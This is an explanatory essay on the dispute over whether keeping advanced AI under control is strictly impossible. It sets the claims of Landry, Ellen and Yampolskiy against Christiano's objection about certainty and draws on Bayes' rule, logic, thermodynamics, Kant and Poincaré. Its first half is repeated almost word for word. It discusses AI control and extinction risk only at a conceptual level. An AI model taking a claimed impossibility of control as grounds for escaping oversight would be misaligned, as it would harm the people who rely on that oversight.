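# Certainty about physical laws and the claim that an AI safety problem is strictly impossible

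## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

A perpetual motion machine would yield work without end. Physicists hold that nobody can build one, because it would break a law of nature. Some writers on AI safety similarly claim that no method, present or future, could keep advanced AI safe over the long term, and that anyone who follows the argument can know this with 100% certainty. Many of their critics answer that nobody can be 100% certain of any claim about the physical world, including conservation of energy. So the disagreement is partly about AI and partly about epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, and the people in it often switch between the two.

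### The exchange

The dispute took its present form on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. In late 2022 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, posted "Presumptive Listening" there. Sixteen months earlier he had read a draft by Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist little known in AI safety, and he had since come to accept its conclusion. The post asked readers to be patient with Landry's arguments. Ellen had tried to write seven summaries of them, but each needed a lot of one-on-one explanation before anyone could follow it, and he advised readers to spend months on the originals.

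Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, gave them what he called a light reading. Following links, he reached an essay in which Landry wrote that it is "100% possible to know" today that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) is 100% impossible, by any method, ever. Christiano replied that this sounded pretty crazy. He wrote that people rarely say such a thing without a very clear argument, and that it would be an exaggerated claim even about perpetual motion machines, whose impossibility is supported by a really strong argument and many years of ordinary science. Landry had likened his method to Galois theory and Gödel's theorem, two sources of impossibility results in mathematics. Christiano wrote that he would very much like to see an argument of that type about alignment,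 but he couldn't find one in the essay.

Ellen answered at length and included a response from Landry. Both focused on the remark about perpetual motion because, in their view, denying certainty on that point means giving up conservation law as a basis for knowing anything. Landry added that he had included the "100%" phrase deliberately to see who would react. Other users voted the reply down to −20. One of them then upvoted it because it showed more work than most comments, and said they were also curious how to evaluate the perpetual motion claim.

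Christiano then made a small concession. He wrote that it would be "a forgivable exaggeration" to say that one can be 100% certain that a perpetual motion machine is 100% impossible. He still considered this an exaggeration, so his view about certainty had not changed, and he forgave it only for perpetual motion. He also said that Landry's talk of proof and 100% confidence had never been his main reason for dismissing the essay.

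Ellen (2023) kept the comparison with perpetual motion in *The Control Problem*, putting perpetual motion machines first in a list of problems that engineers had worked on and that turned out to be impossible. (*Limits to Control*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, dates the post to 2 June 2023.) Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was using the same comparison. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, Fridman asks him for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys human civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy answers that controlling such a system is like building a "perpetual safety machine", and that by analogy with perpetual motion it is impossible.

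Ellen's "Designing for perpetual control" opens with a similar remark that Yampolskiy made in 2024. Ellen published the post between late March and mid-October 2025, since it is missing from a list of forum posts under his user name, Remmelt, that runs to 26 March, and a copy was online by 12 October. The post describes a machine that keeps learning, and therefore modifying itself, for as long as it keeps itself running. Ellen writes that ensuring no modification ever leads to human extinction would be "in some ways" like trying to build a perpetual motion machine. In a long footnote, he discusses the objection from the old thread. Many rationalists, as people in the LessWrong community often call themselves, think that nobody can be fully certain even of physical laws, because new observations could always arrive. Ellen says that when humanity's survival is at stake, the objection that "you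 cannot be 100% certain" is a nitpick and a distraction from the reasoning that matters.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks it is exactly as likely to rain tomorrow as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A credence can also be expressed as odds. A credence of *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so a credence of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1.

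Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for changing a credence when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a dealer shows a wheel that turns with no visible source of power. It must hide either a battery or a wound spring, and an inspector gives odds of 9 to 1 that it hides a battery. A day later the wheel is still turning. If 8 in 10 battery wheels last that long and 2 in 10 spring wheels do, the likelihood ratio is 4. The new odds are 36 to 1, a credence of about 0.97 in the battery.

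A credence of exactly 1 means odds of 1 to 0. Multiplying those odds by any positive likelihood ratio leaves the 0 unchanged, so evidence cannot lower the credence. Rationalists mostly treat Bayes' rule as the model of good reasoning, and they read "100% certain" as claiming a credence of exactly 1. This explains much of the reaction to Landry's sentence.

### Valid and sound arguments

Ellen and Landry use a different vocabulary, which comes from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Someone might argue that every machine with a flywheel creates energy, and that this lathe has a flywheel, so it creates energy. That argument is valid but unsound, because its first premise is false. Someone else might argue that no machine creates energy, and that this lathe is a machine, so it does not create energy. That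 argument is also valid, and it is sound if conservation of energy holds.

A reader can check on paper whether an argument is valid, but checking a premise about lathes or energy requires observing the world. A valid argument therefore gives only conditional certainty, meaning certainty that the conclusion is true if the premises are. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that all the premises are true should have a credence of at least 0.99 in the conclusion, but the argument alone gives them no reason to raise it to 1.

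Ellen accepts both tests. The forum page on limits to control, which he last edited in July 2025, defines "verify" as checking whether an argument's premises are empirically sound and whether its steps are logically valid. Christiano would presumably agree with that definition. The two sides disagree about how confident a person may be in a premise that has passed every empirical test so far. They also disagree about whether Landry's argument has passed either check.

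### The two laws and the two machines

Conservation of energy is the law that the total energy of an isolated system does not change. An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. A battery that holds 100 joules can lift a one-kilogram weight by about 10 metres if the mechanism wastes nothing. No arrangement of gears can lift it 11 metres, because that would take 108 joules.

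Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, apart from fluctuations that are negligible at everyday scales. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts would look the same from outside. A cup of hot coffee in a cool room loses heat until the two are at the same temperature, and the total entropy of the coffee and the room increases. Nobody has ever seen a lukewarm cup draw heat back out of the room and boil. The second law forbids this, although conservation of energy would allow it, since the room would lose as much heat as the coffee gained.

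The second law also limits how much work an engine can get from heat. An engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*₁ and releases waste heat at a lower temperature *T*₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of the heat it takes in into work. This limit is one half between 600 and 300 kelvin, and zero if the two temperatures are equal.

The two kinds of perpetual motion machine correspond to the two laws. A machine of the first kind creates energy, which breaks conservation of energy. An example is a wheel that needs 100 joules for each turn and gives back 110. A machine of the second kind turns heat at a single temperature entirely into work. The usual example is a ship that draws heat from the sea and converts all of it into thrust. The ship creates no energy, since it leaves the water slightly colder, so it breaks only the second law. Motion can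 continue forever without breaking either law, as when a rock drifts through empty space, but it can't do work forever.

It matters which law a writer has in mind, because a working ship of the second kind would not violate conservation of energy. Even a good defence of that law therefore does not show that such a ship is impossible. In the 2022 thread, Landry insisted that conservation was the stronger basis for the argument. In his 2025 footnote, Ellen appeals to both laws, but the machine he defines, which does work without drawing energy from any outside source, is of the first kind.

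### Three senses of "impossible"

People call something impossible when logic or mathematics rules it out, when a law of nature rules it out, or when they have no idea how anyone could do it. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, on the first and third of these senses. Yudkowsky had noticed that people use the word both for a mathematical proof of impossibility, conditional on specified axioms, and for "I can't see any way to do that". He said he had always used it in the latter sense.

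The standard example from mathematics is trisecting an angle. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure with a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. A user in the 2022 thread offered trisection as a model for the kind of claim Landry was making. Even this theorem is conditional on specified axioms. Trisection becomes possible if the ruler has two marks on it, so the theorem covers only the tools and rules that it states.

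The statement "I can't see any way to do that" describes the speaker's ideas, and a new idea can overturn it. In a passage that Yampolskiy also quotes, Yudkowsky gives examples of things it would be very bold to call impossible: heavier-than-air flying machines, useful energy from nuclear reactions, and a trip to the Moon. For a long time, nobody could see how to do any of them.

Perpetual motion does not fit neatly under either of Yudkowsky's headings. Its impossibility follows from the first and second laws of thermodynamics by a short derivation, but physicists learned those laws from experiments rather than stipulating them, as geometers stipulate the use of an unmarked ruler. It seems better to keep a separate category for what physical law rules out, where the derivation can be as rigorous as any in mathematics but its premises are claims about the world.

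Ellen aims at this middle category and beyond it. On the forum page, a "fundamental limit" is an absolute limit that comes from the physics or the information signalling of the system itself. Practical obstacles do not count. The page also lists impossibility theorems among the research aims. Yampolskiy, using Yudkowsky's terms, wants to move the discussion to impossibility of the mathematical type, with proofs "where possible". He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100% safe.

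These are all claims of strict impossibility, meaning that no method could solve the problem. Yudkowsky says such claims cover every approach that anyone has thought of or ever will, so a single counterexample refutes them. He guessed at the time that the problem of building a friendly AI is probably solvable, but that nobody will get round to solving it in time. A person can therefore be extremely pessimistic about AI without believing that the problem is strictly impossible.

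Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and he applies a standard of perfect safety. Ellen requires only that the AI's operations leave the environment within the range that humans need to survive. A proof that nobody can achieve perfect safety would not show that nobody can meet Ellen's standard. In the dispute between Landry, Ellen and Christiano, the control problem means the more modest task of keeping self-sufficient, self-modifying AI from causing human extinction for as long as it runs.

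### Impossible, and certainly impossible

Landry's sentence uses "100%" to make two different claims. "100% impossible" means that no method would work, which is a claim about the world. "100% possible to know" is about people and their evidence. Either claim can be true without the other. Trisecting every angle with compass and unmarked ruler was as impossible in 1800 as it is now, but nobody had a proof then. Before 1903, some people were quite sure, wrongly, that no heavier-than-air machine would ever carry a person under its own power.

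Ellen's footnote conflates the two by defining "impossible" as 100% certain to be false. On that definition, anyone who is not 100% certain that a perpetual motion machine can't be built must be saying that one is possible. Landry read Christiano this way, as leaving room for some especially creative engineer to build one someday. This seems to me a misreading of the Bayesian position.

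## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

A perpetual motion machine would produce work forever. Physicists hold that nobody can build one because it would break a law of nature. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety similarly claim that no method, present or future, could keep advanced AI safe over the long term, and that anyone who follows the argument can know this with 100% certainty. Many of their critics answer that nobody can be 100% certain of any claim about the physical world, including conservation of energy. The disagreement is therefore partly about AI and partly about epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, and participants often shift from one to the other.

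### The exchange

The dispute took its present form on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. In late 2022 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, posted "Presumptive Listening" there. Sixteen months earlier he had read a draft by Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist little known in AI safety, and he had since come to accept its conclusion. Ellen had tried to write seven summaries of Landry's arguments, but each needed a lot of one-on-one explanation before anyone could follow it. He asked readers in the post to be patient and advised them to spend months on the originals.

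Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, gave them what he called a light reading. He followed links to an essay in which Landry wrote that it is "100% possible to know" today that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) is 100% impossible, by any method, ever. Christiano replied that this sounded pretty crazy. He wrote that people rarely say such a thing without a very clear argument, and that the claim would be exaggerated even for perpetual motion machines, whose impossibility is backed by a really strong argument and many years of ordinary science. Landry had likened his method to Galois theory and Gödel's theorem, two sources of impossibility results in mathematics. Christiano wrote that he would very much like to see an argument of that type about alignment, but he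 couldn't find one in the essay.

Ellen replied at length and included a response from Landry. Both focused on the remark about perpetual motion because, in their view, denying certainty there means giving up conservation law as a basis for knowing anything. Landry added that he had included the "100%" phrase on purpose, to see who would react. Other users voted the reply down to −20. One user then gave it a strong upvote because it showed more work than most comments, and said they were also curious how anyone should evaluate the perpetual motion claim.

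Christiano then conceded a little. He wrote that it would be "a forgivable exaggeration" to say that one can be 100% certain that a perpetual motion machine is 100% impossible. He still considered the claim an exaggeration, so his view about certainty had not changed, and he forgave it only for perpetual motion. He also said that Landry's talk of proof and 100% confidence had never been his main reason for dismissing the essay.

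Ellen (2023) kept the comparison in *The Control Problem*, putting perpetual motion machines first in a list of problems that engineers had worked on and that turned out to be impossible. (LessWrong's index page *Limits to Control* dates the post to 2 June 2023.) In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, Fridman asks for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys human civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answers that controlling such a system is like building a "perpetual safety machine" and, by analogy with perpetual motion, is impossible.

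Ellen's "Designing for perpetual control", posted between late March and mid-October 2025, opens with a 2024 remark of Yampolskiy's along these lines. The post describes a machine that keeps learning, and therefore modifying itself, for as long as it keeps itself running. Ellen writes that making sure no modification ever leads to human extinction would be "in some ways" like trying to build a perpetual motion machine. In a long footnote, he responds to the objection from the old thread. Many rationalists, as people in the LessWrong community often call themselves, think that new observations could always arrive, so nobody can be fully certain even of physical laws. Ellen calls the objection that "you cannot be 100% certain" a nitpick when humanity's survival is at stake, and a distraction from the reasoning that matters.

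### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is exactly as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A credence of *p* can also be written as odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so a credence of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9 to 1.

Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for changing a credence when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds:

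new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a dealer shows off a wheel that turns with no visible source of power. An inspector is certain that it hides either a battery or a wound spring, and gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the battery. A day later the wheel is still turning. If 8 in 10 battery wheels last that long and 2 in 10 spring wheels do, the likelihood ratio is 4. The new odds are 36 to 1, a credence of about 0.97 in the battery.

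A credence of exactly 1 means odds of 1 to 0. Multiplying those odds by any positive likelihood ratio leaves the 0 unchanged, so evidence cannot lower the credence. Rationalists mostly treat Bayes' rule as the model of good reasoning, and they read "100% certain" as a claim of credence exactly 1. This explains much of the reaction to Landry's sentence.

### Valid and sound arguments

Ellen and Landry use different terms, taken from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. One valid argument is that every machine with a flywheel creates energy and this lathe has a flywheel, so this lathe creates energy. It is unsound because its first premise is false. Another valid argument is that no machine creates energy and this lathe is a machine, so this lathe does not create energy. This argument is also sound if conservation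 of energy holds.

A reader can check on paper whether an argument is valid, but checking a premise about lathes or energy requires observing the world. A valid argument therefore provides only conditional certainty, which is certainty that the conclusion holds if the premises do. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that all the premises are true should have a credence of at least 0.99 in the conclusion, but the argument alone gives them no reason to raise it to 1.

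Ellen accepts both tests. LessWrong's page on limits to control, which he last edited in July 2025, defines "verify" as checking whether an argument's premises are empirically sound and whether its steps are logically valid. Christiano would presumably agree with that definition. The two sides disagree about how confident a person may be in a premise that has passed every empirical test so far and, separately, about whether Landry's argument has passed either check.

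### The two laws and the two machines

Conservation of energy is the law that total energy stays constant in an isolated system, meaning one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. A battery that holds 100 joules can lift a one-kilogram weight about 10 metres if the mechanism wastes no energy. No arrangement of gears can lift it 11 metres, because that would take 108 joules.

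The second law of thermodynamics is that the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, apart from fluctuations that are negligible at everyday scales. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts would look the same from outside. When a cup of hot coffee in a cool room loses heat until the two are at the same temperature, the total entropy of the coffee and the room goes up. Nobody has ever seen a lukewarm cup draw heat from the room and boil. The second law rules this out, even though conservation of energy would allow it, since the coffee would gain exactly the heat that the room lost.

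The second law also limits how much work an engine can get from heat. An engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*₁ and releases waste heat at a lower temperature *T*₂ (both in kelvin, which count from absolute zero) can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of the heat it takes in into work. This limit is one half for an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin, and zero if the two temperatures are equal.

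The two kinds of perpetual motion machine correspond to the two laws. A machine of the first kind creates energy, which breaks conservation of energy. An example is a wheel that needs 100 joules for each turn and gives back 110. A machine of the second kind turns heat at a single temperature wholly into work. The usual example is a ship that draws heat from the sea and converts all of it into thrust, leaving slightly colder water behind. The ship creates no energy, so it breaks only the second law. Endless motion alone breaks neither law. A rock drifting through empty space will carry on indefinitely, but it cannot do work forever.

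It matters which law a writer has in mind, because a working ship of the second kind would not violate conservation of energy. Even a good defence of that law therefore does not show that such a ship is impossible. In the 2022 thread, Landry insisted that conservation was the stronger basis for the argument. Ellen appeals to both laws in his 2025 footnote, but he defines a machine of the first kind, one that does work without drawing energy from any outside source.

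### Three senses of "impossible"

People call something impossible when logic or mathematics rules it out, when a law of nature rules it out, or when they have no idea how anyone could do it. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, on the first and third of these senses. Yudkowsky had noticed that people use the word both for a mathematical proof of impossibility, conditional on specified axioms, and for "I can't see any way to do that". He said that all his own uses had been of the second kind.

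The standard example from mathematics is trisecting an angle. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure with a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. A user in the 2022 thread offered trisection as a model for the kind of claim Landry was making. Even this result is "conditional on specified axioms". Trisection becomes possible if the ruler has two marks on it, so the theorem covers only the tools and rules in its statement.

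Someone who says "I can't see any way to do that" is reporting on their own ideas, and a new idea can overturn the statement. In a passage that Yampolskiy also quotes, Yudkowsky gives heavier-than-air flying machines, useful energy from nuclear reactions, and a trip to the Moon as examples of things it would be very bold to call impossible. For a long time nobody could see how to achieve any of them.

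Perpetual motion does not fit neatly under either of Yudkowsky's headings. Its impossibility follows from the first and second laws of thermodynamics by a short derivation, as a mathematical result follows from axioms. But physicists learned these laws from experiments; they did not stipulate them the way geometers stipulate the use of an unmarked ruler. It seems better to keep a separate category for what physical law rules out, because the derivation can be as rigorous as any in mathematics but still start from a claim about the world.

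Ellen aims at this middle category and beyond it. The LessWrong page describes a "fundamental limit" as an absolute limit that comes from the physics or information signalling of the system itself, not from practical obstacles. The page also lists impossibility theorems among the aims of the research. Yampolskiy, using Yudkowsky's terms, wants to move the discussion to mathematical impossibility, with proofs "where possible". He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for 100% safe AI.

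All of these are claims of strict impossibility, meaning that no method could solve the problem. Yudkowsky says that such claims cover every approach anyone has thought of or ever will, so a single counterexample would refute them. At the time, he guessed that the problem of building a friendly AI was probably solvable but that nobody would solve it in time. A person can therefore be extremely pessimistic about AI without believing in strict impossibility.

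Writers also differ over what they are calling impossible. Yampolskiy defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and he applies a standard of perfect safety. Ellen requires only that the AI's operations leave the environment within the range that humans need to survive. A proof that perfect safety is impossible would not show that Ellen's weaker standard is impossible to meet. In the dispute between Landry, Ellen and Christiano, the control problem is the more modest one of keeping self-sufficient, self-modifying AI from causing human extinction for as long as it runs.

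### Impossible, and certainly impossible

Landry's sentence uses "100%" in two different claims. "100% impossible" is a claim about the world, that no method would work, while "100% possible to know" is a claim about people and their evidence. Either can fail without the other. Trisecting every angle with compass and unmarked ruler was already impossible in 1800, although nobody had a proof yet. Before 1903, some people were quite sure, wrongly, that no heavier-than-air machine would ever carry a person under its own power.

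Ellen's footnote conflates the two by defining "impossible" as 100% certain to be false. By that definition, anyone less than 100% certain that a perpetual motion machine can't exist must be saying that one is possible. Landry misread Christiano this way, as leaving room for some especially creative engineer to build one someday. If someone has a credence of 0.999999 that no such machine can exist, the remaining millionth covers the possibility that people have got the laws wrong. It doesn't give each engineer a one-in-a-million chance, because if the laws hold, every engineer's chance is zero.

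The two claims mix easily in Yampolskiy's interviews. In September 2026 he told Nate Hagens, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), that he was trying to publish more proofs to convince doubters that this is an impossibility result, like perpetual motion. In an undated interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, he put the chances of a perpetual safety machine at "close to zero". Fridman, introducing him in 2024, said he puts the probability of AI killing everyone at 99.99%, with many more nines to follow. The show notes to the Hagens interview, *Don't Build Gods*, describe his ninety-nine percent as an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast, though that is the producers' wording.

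This need not be a contradiction. A problem is either impossible to solve or it isn't, and the numbers may express how sure Yampolskiy is that this one is impossible. They could also fall short of 100% partly because superintelligence might never be built; he told Info-Tech Research Group that his conclusion depends on a chain of assumptions that starts with someone building it. Still, "impossible" and "close to zero" are different claims, and a listener cannot easily tell which one he means to defend.

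Four questions separate the sides, and a person could agree with Landry on one and with Christiano on the next.

- How secure are the laws? Conservation of energy and the second law may have so much evidence behind them that doubt is idle, or there may be conditions in which they need qualifying.
- How reliable are arguments that look airtight? True premises are no help if the author has made a slip in one of the steps. Landry's essay refers to a proof, and Christiano could not find it there.
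- Do the laws imply anything about AI? A perpetual motion machine would break a law that anyone can name. Ellen's post offers a resemblance between that machine and a permanently safe AI, and a resemblance is a good deal less than a derivation.
- Does the remaining doubt change a decision? Ellen thinks that a verified impossibility result should be enough to move resources from research on controlling AGI to stopping its development. If so, a person with a credence of 0.999 in that result and a person with a credence of 1 should probably do the same thing.

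## The deductive view: the law is a fixed premise

Landry and Ellen think people can know with complete certainty that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine. They defend this with three arguments in their 2022 reply to Christiano and in Ellen's 2025 footnote. They tend to run the arguments together, though each can fail without the others failing. Ellen argues that a proof from never-falsified premises gives full certainty within its model. Landry argues that anyone who doubts conservation of energy gives up the means of knowing anything. Ellen also argues that if the objection "you can't be 100% certain" defeats the claim that safe AI is impossible, it also defeats the claim that safe AI is possible.

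### Certainty within a model

Ellen asks how to prove by contradiction that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. He grants that the proof needs premises about the physical world as well as logic, and he supplies the second law of thermodynamics and conservation of energy.

Suppose a wheel does 10 joules of work on its surroundings with every turn, takes in no energy, and ends each turn in exactly the state in which it began. Since its state is the same, it holds as much energy as before. But it has given out 10 joules and taken in none, so by conservation of energy it must hold 10 joules less. This is a contradiction, so no such wheel exists. A wheel that changes as it turns can do the work for a while by using stored energy, but a store of 1,000 joules is empty after 100 turns.

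Ellen himself raises the objection that more observations might show that one of the laws fails in some cases. He answers that this doesn't matter in practice, because people have only the observations they have made so far, or in theory, because later observations cannot change whether the conclusion follows within the model. He suspects Christiano of demanding a complete record of every past and future attempt to falsify the law, which he compares to "Solomonoff induction in a time machine". (Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that weighs every hypothesis a computer could express, favouring the simpler ones. No real computer can carry it out in full.) Ellen asks how anyone could soundly establish even a probability, since nobody has such a record.

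Much of this is right, and a Bayesian can accept it. In the notation of probability, a valid proof gives

P(conclusion | premises) = 1

where the bar means "given". No later observation can lower that number. If physicists found a leak in conservation of energy tomorrow, the proof about the wheel would still be valid. Christiano never denied this.

What an engineer wants to know, though, is the probability of the conclusion itself:

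P(conclusion) = P(conclusion | premises) × P(premises) + P(conclusion | premises false) × P(premises false)

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.999999 in the premises, and thinks that if they are false there is still an even chance that nobody can build the machine. Their credence in the conclusion should be 0.9999995. This is higher than their credence in the premises because the law might fail only where no engineer could exploit the failure. It is still below 1, and the proof cannot raise it to 1.

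Ellen says that within the model one can "100% soundly know" that the machine is impossible. But a sound argument needs true premises, and the premises he describes are ones that nobody has falsified, which could still be false. In 1800, a physicist could have validly derived from Newtonian mechanics that a steady push will eventually accelerate a body past any speed. No known observation contradicted the premises, but the conclusion is false, because nothing can accelerate a body past the speed of light.

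Ellen could define "100% possible to know" as "validly derivable from premises that no observation has contradicted". Landry's sentence would then be true of perpetual motion, and hardly anyone would object. But by the same definition, the physicist of 1800 knew something with 100% certainty that was false. Most people would reject a definition of "know" that allows this.

His question about probabilities is easier to answer than he suggests, because a person can reject a credence of 1 without being able to calculate the right credence. The inspector who gave odds of 9 to 1 that a wheel hid a battery may be unable to defend choosing 9 to 1 rather than 12 to 1. She can still be confident that the odds are not infinite, since she can describe what she would find inside the wheel if she were wrong.

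Ellen also argues that if possible error rules out certainty, nobody can be 100% certain that 2 + 2 = 5 is impossible. An axiom could be wrong, or the reader may never have seen the formal derivation or may misremember it. He is okay with using "100%" that strictly, but he doesn't think anyone can do much with such possibilities except discuss them philosophically. This is fair for 2 + 2, but mistakes are a greater concern in longer proofs, and Ellen says Landry's case fills hundreds of dense pages.

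Ellen also imagines Gödel announcing, in Landry's style, that it is "100% knowable" that no formal axiomatic system can be both consistent and complete. (A complete system can prove or disprove every statement in its language.) The theorem is false as Ellen words it, because Presburger arithmetic, which covers the addition of whole numbers but not multiplication, is both consistent and complete. Gödel's theorem is certain only for systems whose axioms a computer could list and which can express enough arithmetic. It also has no empirical premises, which Ellen himself says a proof about AI would need.

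### Landry's argument from symmetry

Landry wants more than conditional certainty. In his part of the 2022 reply, he argues roughly that conservation of energy differs from ordinary premises because nobody can doubt it and continue reasoning.

1. Conservation of matter and energy is an instance of a more general idea, symmetry.
2. Physicists describe all of physics, and even what it is for something to be a law, in terms of symmetry.
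3. Logic is a matter of symmetry too. A reflection preserves shape, and a step in a proof preserves truth.
4. So anyone who refuses to be certain of conservation is rejecting symmetry, and with it logic and every basis for knowing anything.

Landry uses "symmetry" to mean a kind of constancy. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 128*, his examples are a shape that looks the same when flipped and matter, whose amount stays the same over time. Ellen's shorter version, in *Designing for perpetual control*, is that many rationalists treat Bayesian statistics as more fundamental than conservation of energy, although without conservation there could be no consistent observations of a world and materialism would no longer work.

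The physics in step 1 is respectable. Gross (1995), in *Symmetry in Physics*, recounts that until the twentieth century physicists regarded conservation laws as consequences of the laws of motion rather than of the symmetries underlying them. That view changed partly because Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that, in a wide class of theories, energy is conserved if the laws do not change over time.

A made-up example shows how conservation of energy is connected to physical laws staying the same over time. Suppose gravity were 10% weaker on Mondays. Lifting a one-kilogram weight by 10 metres would take about 88 joules on a Monday, and lowering it on Tuesday would release about 98 joules. Repeating this would yield about 10 joules a week indefinitely. Conservation of energy rules this out, and so does the claim that gravity works the same way every day.

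The same example undermines steps 2 and 4. People in the Monday world could weigh things, keep records and predict next week's weights exactly. Their law of gravity would include the day of the week. They could also reason about it as well as anyone, since "all weights are lighter on Mondays, and this is a weight" would still imply that this one is lighter on Mondays. Consistent observation needs some regularity in the world, but it doesn't need conservation, so Ellen's claim that it does looks false, or at least needs an argument that he doesn't give.

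Step 3 has a worse problem. To make logic resemble a mirror, Landry says that every allowable transformation in a proof has an allowable inverse, so that if X gives Z by some method, Z gives X by the inverse method. Some steps can be reversed this way, such as adding 3 to both sides of an equation, but many can't. For example, "it is cold and wet" implies "it is wet", but the reverse doesn't hold, because it could be warm and wet.

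Landry's own case depends on deducing a particular claim from a general law. If no machine creates energy, then this wheel does not create energy. The reverse inference is invalid, because one wheel that creates no energy does not prove that energy is conserved throughout the universe.

He could drop the claim about inverses and say only that valid steps preserve truth from premises to conclusion. That would be correct, but valid inference and time symmetry would then have little in common beyond the word "preserve", because a symmetry in physics is a change that has an inverse. For example, a second reflection undoes the first.

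Even if logic and conservation were both symmetries, doubting one would not mean doubting the other. In 1957, physicists found from the decay of radioactive cobalt that nature does not always treat left and right alike. They gave up mirror symmetry as a rule for all of physics, though it had once seemed obvious and is the example Landry uses to explain valid inference. They did not have to give up logic, which they used to draw this conclusion from the data.

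### Kant and the weight of smoke

Several philosophers have made similar but much better arguments than Landry's, claiming that some principles are preconditions of experience, so no experience could count against them. If one of them had shown this for conservation of energy, Landry would have his fixed premise.

Immanuel Kant came closest to making the claim outright. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued for a principle he called the First Analogy. In the second edition's wording, substance persists through all change, and its quantity in nature "is neither increased nor diminished". Kant reasoned that people experience events as happening one after another or together but cannot perceive time itself, so the things they do perceive must contain something lasting against which they can notice change. He called this substance. If new substances could come into existence and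 others cease to exist, he argued, events would belong to two separate streams of time, which he thought absurd.

Kant shows how deeply people take this for granted with the story of a philosopher who was asked how much smoke weighs. The philosopher replied that you subtract the weight of the ashes from the weight of the wood. He assumed, without ever having tested it, that matter must survive burning.

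This seems partly right, since people could hardly date events in a world where nothing lasted from one moment to the next. But dating events doesn't require the total amount of substance to be exactly constant. If every mountain lost one atom a century, plenty of things would still last long enough to tell the time by. Kant replies that nobody could ever perceive a substance absolutely ceasing to be. He may be right, but somebody with accurate enough scales could infer it.

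Another difficulty is which quantity stays constant. Friedman (2002), in *Kant, Kuhn, And The Rationality Of Science*, counts conservation of mass among the laws that Kant thought people could know without relying on experience, along with the law of inertia and the equality of action and reaction. He adds that scientists no longer believe Kant's examples are even true. When uranium nuclei split in a reactor, the fragments have about 0.1% less mass than the original nuclei. Landry avoids this problem by stating his law for matter and energy together, but that formulation comes from twentieth-century physics. If Kant's argument worked, it would have made the older, false version just as certain.

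The philosopher was also wrong about the smoke. Burning wood takes oxygen from the air. If 10 kilograms of dry wood burn completely and leave 100 grams of ash, his method gives 9.9 kilograms of smoke, but the gases that go up the chimney weigh more than 20 kilograms. Matter was conserved, but he had also relied on an unstated second premise, that nothing else had entered the fire. Even if a law is perfectly certain, people can apply it to a particular fire or machine only by adding premises about that fire or machine, and those premises may be much less certain than the law.

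### How Poincaré made the law certain

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how a law learned from experiments could become one that no experiment can overturn. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), he examined the case of energy.

He starts with the case where the law is clearest, a group of particles isolated from everything else, whose forces on one another depend only on their positions. Their energy is the sum of potential energy, which depends only on position, and kinetic energy, which is proportional to the squares of their speeds. Apart from changes of unit and zero point, only one constant quantity splits up in this way, so physicists know exactly what the law means and can test it.

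The energy of moving electric charges, however, depends on their charge, position and velocity all at once, so the split fails. If some total stays constant, so do its square and every other function of it. Without the split, there is no mathematical reason to call one of these quantities the energy rather than another. Poincaré says that, for the whole universe, the law reduces to "there is something which remains constant". He calls this a kind of tautology, since any world governed by deterministic laws will have constant quantities of some sort.

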